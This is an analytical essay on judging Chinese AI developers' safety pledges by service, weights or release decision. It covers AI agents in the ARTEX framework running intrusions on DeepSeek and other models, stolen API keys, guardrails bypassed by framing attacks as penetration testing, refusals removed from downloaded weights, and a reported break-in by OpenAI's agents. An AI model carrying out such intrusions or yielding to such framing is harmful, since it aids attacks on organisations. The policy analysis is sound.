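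No public source gives a value for *q*, but several investigations in autumn 2026 looked at the models attackers use. On 29 October, the security company CrowdStrike published a report on Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how the group used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan an intrusion and choose the commands while a human picks the targets. Over 11 days, a single ARTEX controller targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of them. It told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes intrusions in which it had only moderate confidence.

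ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The press accounts do not specify whether the group used DeepSeek's own API, a third-party host or its own copy of the weights. The software's design doesn't show which of these it used either. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Anthropic, OpenAI or any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. Programs for running downloaded weights commonly offer that interface too.

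There is one hint of self-hosting: Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* suggests that the group, which used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion, may have cut its costs by running language models in its own environment. Cost is a weak reason to infer self-hosting, because DeepSeek is very cheap. Franzen reported an off-peak V4.1-Flash price of $0.003 per million tokens for input the service has recently processed, so 1.4 billion tokens would cost about four dollars at that rate. The real bill would be higher because some of the input is always new, but agents resend much of their history at every step. Even at Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.3, the same input would cost between $364 and $1,960. A group that attacks foreign ministries can afford that, though it might still prefer its own servers for secrecy.

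If the group used DeepSeek's API, the company's service let through a huge volume of attack traffic, and DeepSeek did badly by the standard of those who would judge the service. If the group ran the weights itself, DeepSeek's filter could not block the traffic, as those who would judge the weights would expect. The attack therefore counts against DeepSeek on either view, but for different reasons.

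Other cases show attackers using hosted services, including closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) describes an attacker who ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for additional sessions, and asked Anthropic's Claude, which is available only as a hosted service, to help find buyers for the stolen data. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded ARTEX agents stealing the access keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then using them to run the search for more. An attacker using stolen keys pays nothing, and any account the provider closes in response belongs to the victim.

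Price, ability and weak safeguards all seem to influence which models hackers choose. The FBI examined ARTEX installations under attackers' control and found Chinese models the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the bureau attributes this to the models' capabilities, their relatively low cost and their "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Penetration testing means authorised attacks that look for weaknesses. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, gave similar reasons in August and added that hackers value the ability to customise DeepSeek's models, which suggests that at least some of them use the weights. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 had recorded no incidents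 involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

Attackers apparently look for the cheapest capable model that won't refuse the job. Hosted services often met that description in 2026, which gave attackers less reason to look for an altered copy of the weights. This doesn't apply to biological weapons, where hosted services may refuse more often and a misuser has more reason to look for an altered copy.

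Investigators may be able to determine whether attackers using ARTEX rely on a developer's API, a third-party host or their own machines. The framework's settings should include the address it sends requests to, and CrowdStrike found ARTEX configuration files in the South Korean case. Researchers had also found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet by early November. A count of the request addresses would show how often attackers use each option.

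### The case for the release decision

On a third view, a pledge should be judged by how the developer decided whether to publish the weights. If neither a filter nor a trained refusal reliably survives a download, a refusal rate is weak evidence of what a determined person can do with the model, and the decision to publish is the developer's last chance to prevent that misuse. The test is therefore whether the developer first assessed the risk based on what the model can do without its refusals, and whether it was prepared to withhold the weights.

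Among Chinese sources, Tse and colleagues come closest to this position, since they want models tested under hostile fine-tuning before release. OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it tested gpt-oss. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that, under a rule it set itself, Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

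One objection to the first premise is that leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a safeguard that survives download, at least in part. Supporters can easily accept this and count the choice of training data as part of a careful release, since a developer has to make that choice before publishing anything.

A more serious worry is that, under this position, a company could run an assessment, find a high risk, publish the weights anyway and claim to have kept its promise. To prevent this, the pledge needs a risk threshold above which the company will not publish. The Seoul commitments have such a clause, but each company sets its own threshold.

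Moonshot's rule shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It compares a new model with existing ones, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, so a series of permitted releases can still raise capabilities to a dangerous level. The rule also seems to count closed models as part of the frontier. If so, Moonshot could publish the weights of a model as capable as a closed American one that its developer considers too dangerous to offer without filters.

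Another difficulty is that the rule's verdict can depend on the test, as it does for GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai rather than Moonshot. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 solved 84.5 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, which measures skill at finding known flaws, and the next best model solved 83.8 per cent. That result would mean GLM-5.3 extended the frontier, though its lead is about ten tasks out of 1,507 and could easily be chance. On ExploitBench, which measures skill at turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, behind the leading closed model at 78.0 per cent.

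Outsiders can send prompts to a service or run the weights, but only the company knows what it tested and whether a bad result would have stopped the release. Supporters of the third position can ask companies to publish the method and the threshold beforehand, or to give independent testers the weights before everyone else. Without such measures, it is the hardest position to apply, even though it addresses the best question.

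### Four release decisions in 2026

Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each limited a leading model in the second half of 2026. Their choices may show that Chinese developers now take the release decision seriously, though all four had other possible motives.

#### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skill, which developed "faster than we expected", according to its model card. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in building attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 29.

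Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime. Axios describes a programme that gave access only to selected security partners, but SemiAnalysis (2026) lists Z.ai's API and coding subscription among the ways to use the model at launch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives subscription prices from $18 to $168 a month. The partner programme may have covered a less restricted form of access. If so, only the weights were delayed, and ordinary customers could already send requests.

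Little is known about what Z.ai tested. DeepLearning.AI's article describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The news digest baeke.info (2026) adds that Z.ai planned "hardening", which would mean changing the model or its protections. The model card published with the weights lists scores for coding and cyber skill but no results on refusals, misuse or altered copies. If the hardening was meant to make the model refuse to carry out attacks, it had little effect, because Irregular met no refusals when it tested the released weights on 13 offensive tasks.

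Before the evaluation had finished, Z.ai also announced how long the delay would last, promising the weights "soon in two weeks", according to SemiAnalysis. The company could have extended the delay if it had found something alarming, but setting a date in advance suggests that it expected to publish whatever the tests showed. While the larger model's weights were still unreleased, Z.ai published those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

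The delay is weak evidence of caution, because offering the service first is common. Moonshot planned a gap of 11 days for Kimi K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba planned a week for Qwen3.8-Max. During the gap, everyone who wants the model has to buy it from the developer or its partners, which is good for revenue. A warning that a model is too capable to publish immediately is also good publicity. But export rules can't explain Z.ai's choice, because the government didn't propose them until October.

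Z.ai's delay stands out for its stated purpose and the company's work with defenders. According to baeke.info, the company said at launch that its models and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, of which 53 were public and 2,383 were still under embargo. Two weeks is a short time to repair so many, and anyone with the weights could then look for the same flaws. Tying the delay to the repairs would therefore have been a stronger precaution than setting a fixed period.

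#### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's two releases are useful to compare because the company behaved differently three months apart. Four days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI published an assessment that found the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published the weights anyway, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* says they arrived as promised. The release was defensible under Moonshot's later rule because Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe result on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on about 20.

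The asterisk refers to the licence. Its conditions for companies that sell access resemble those for K3.1 Pro. Because these conditions exempt internal use, they protect Moonshot's revenue but don't stop a group that runs the model for its own use.

Moonshot removed cyber-related material from two stages of K3.1 Pro's training but kept the material on general programming. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* identifies the stages as mid-training, when the model learns from large collections of text, and reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards.

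In Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro failed twice as many problems as a comparable version without the restriction. But it still solved about 90% as many, and it did better than the previous Kimi model. Nobody has independently verified these results. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is not perfect.

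Ding and Anderson connect the recent cuts with the government's plan to ban exports of certain attack tools. The plan can hardly explain the training of K3.1 Pro unless Moonshot knew of it in advance. The government announced the plan on 16 October and Moonshot launched the model a week later, so the company must have chosen its training data well before the announcement.

#### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Yao Shunyu, the company's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level that could cause real harm. Ding and Anderson report no figures for the reduction, so it could be small or large.

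Tencent had also published the weights of a preview version before the final model. In the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, Tencent says it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks". This is a sensible way to find ordinary bugs, which users report and the next version fixes, but a poor way to find dangerous abilities, because the fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. If the preview had the cyber skills that Tencent later reduced, attackers can keep using it. The preview is also much smaller than Kimi K3, at 770 billion parameters according to Tencent, and so cheaper to run.

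#### Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Alibaba took the most restrictive step when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing the weights. Because outsiders can't download the model, they can't remove its refusals. By the third position's standard, this would be the best of the four decisions if Alibaba had made it because of an assessment.

Ding and Anderson report no explanation from Alibaba, and other motives fit at least as well. Every customer of a closed model pays the company or a partner. Alibaba had also kept its earlier Max models closed until August, so it may have returned to its usual practice. The export proposal, whose consultation had closed the day before, would also require a licence to publish the weights of a restricted model but not to offer the model through an API.

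Alibaba had removed attack-related data and added safety training, which shows some concern for misuse. But a company could do both for a hosted model without considering whether the weights were safe to publish, so a good outcome does not prove that the company kept a promise to assess that risk.

### What defenders gain from open weights

Judging a release only by its worst possible use ignores the reasons for publishing. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights. According to CBS News, they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, increase transparency and help people find and fix flaws. On security, they mainly argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

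Hugging Face's experience that month supports them. When the company investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its analysis as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used an open-weight model instead. A special access programme for trusted defenders might have solved the problem, but a victim may have no time to apply during an attack. Moonshot makes the related point that owners of older systems that receive little attention could use an open model to inspect them.

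Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

Some of the benefits also don't depend on publishing the weights. Z.ai and its partners found the 2,436 flaws before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, and the company offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model. It could have continued both without releasing the weights.

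The letter opposes a ban, and someone can agree with it while still expecting developers to test altered copies before release. But the benefits affect what threshold is reasonable. If a model helps defenders far more than attackers, a developer could justify publishing it at a level of capability that would otherwise be too risky. The third position allows for this, but a test of the weights alone doesn't because it measures only the harm.

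### Four test cases

The three positions agree on easy examples, such as a weak model with a well-guarded service. The following cases separate them.

| Case | Judged by the service | Judged by the weights | Judged by the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict app, with weights that never refuse | Kept | Broken | Depends on what the model can do and whether the developer checked |
| Careful weights behind an unfiltered API | Kept if the trained refusals hold up | Kept for unaltered copies, doubtful for altered ones | Depends on the same two things; refusals count for little |
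| Weights published with a working filter | Depends on the developer's own service | The filter doesn't count, because users can leave it out | The filter counts against harm from honest companies' products |
| Weights published after a delay | The delay doesn't matter | The delay matters only if the weights changed | Kept if the tests were serious and could have stopped the release |

DeepSeek's R1 is close to the case of a developer that puts a filter over less safe weights, and V3 without its filter is a rough example of a developer that offers safer weights unfiltered. Under jailbreaks, R1 behind its filter gave far fewer unsafe answers than V3 without one, so the first developer would look better if critics judged the service. But R1's weights without the filter gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3's, so the second developer's download would be much safer. A company that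 expects critics to look only at its service has good reason to spend money on filters and little reason to train safer weights.

The second case also exposes a weakness in judging a pledge by the weights. As long as nobody alters the model, the API and the download give similar answers, so the first two positions agree. They disagree only when somebody removes the refusals. If critics then count the altered copy against the developer, the developer gets no credit for careful training, even though that training protects everyone who uses an unaltered copy.

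In the third case, a filter packaged with the weights helps a hospital that wants a safe assistant for its patients, but it doesn't stop an attacker who deletes it. Whether the developer has done enough depends on the harm, so a single verdict on the release would be misleading. Judging the release decision is the best approach here, provided that the developer assessed the model with and without the filter.

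The fourth case is the only one in which timing matters, and GLM-5.3 shows why it shouldn't matter much. Two weeks of tests on altered copies, with a threshold set beforehand, would be a real safeguard, but outsiders couldn't distinguish them from two weeks of exclusive sales.

### Judging each clause by the artifact it names

Critics could judge each clause of a pledge by the artifact it names, rather than choosing one position for the whole pledge, because the clauses of the Seoul and Chinese commitments cover different things. A promise to encrypt operational data would apply to the hosted service, a promise to secure unreleased weights to the files on the developer's own machines, and a promise of safety measures when open-sourcing a model to the release. Separate judgments would be more informative than a single verdict, since a company could keep one clause and break another.

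On the natural reading, the phrase "model or system" in the most important Seoul clauses requires a company to assess whatever it deploys, so a company that offers both a service and a download has to assess both. A company might read the phrase as permission to choose one of the two, but people don't normally understand such promises that way. For example, a hospital that promises to sterilise every instrument or implant before using it can't leave the implants dirty because it cleaned the instruments.

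Even then, identifying the artifact a pledge covers doesn't settle what measures it requires. Z.ai's two weeks and Moonshot's filtered training data could both count as the "appropriate" measures that the Chinese pledge requires. The method also doesn't settle who is responsible for copies that the developer neither runs nor made, such as a third-party host's service or an abliterated version on Hugging Face. It could also encourage weaker pledges, because a company that doesn't want to be judged by its weights can name only its service in the next one.

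Moonshot was not an initial signatory of either pledge, so its own statement about K3.1 Pro is the clearest promise to hold it to. That statement specifies open weights and uses the frontier of cyber capability as its standard. But the published result comes from Moonshot's internal test, which compares the model with another version of itself. To check the promise, an outside tester would have to run the released weights and the best closed models on the same tasks.
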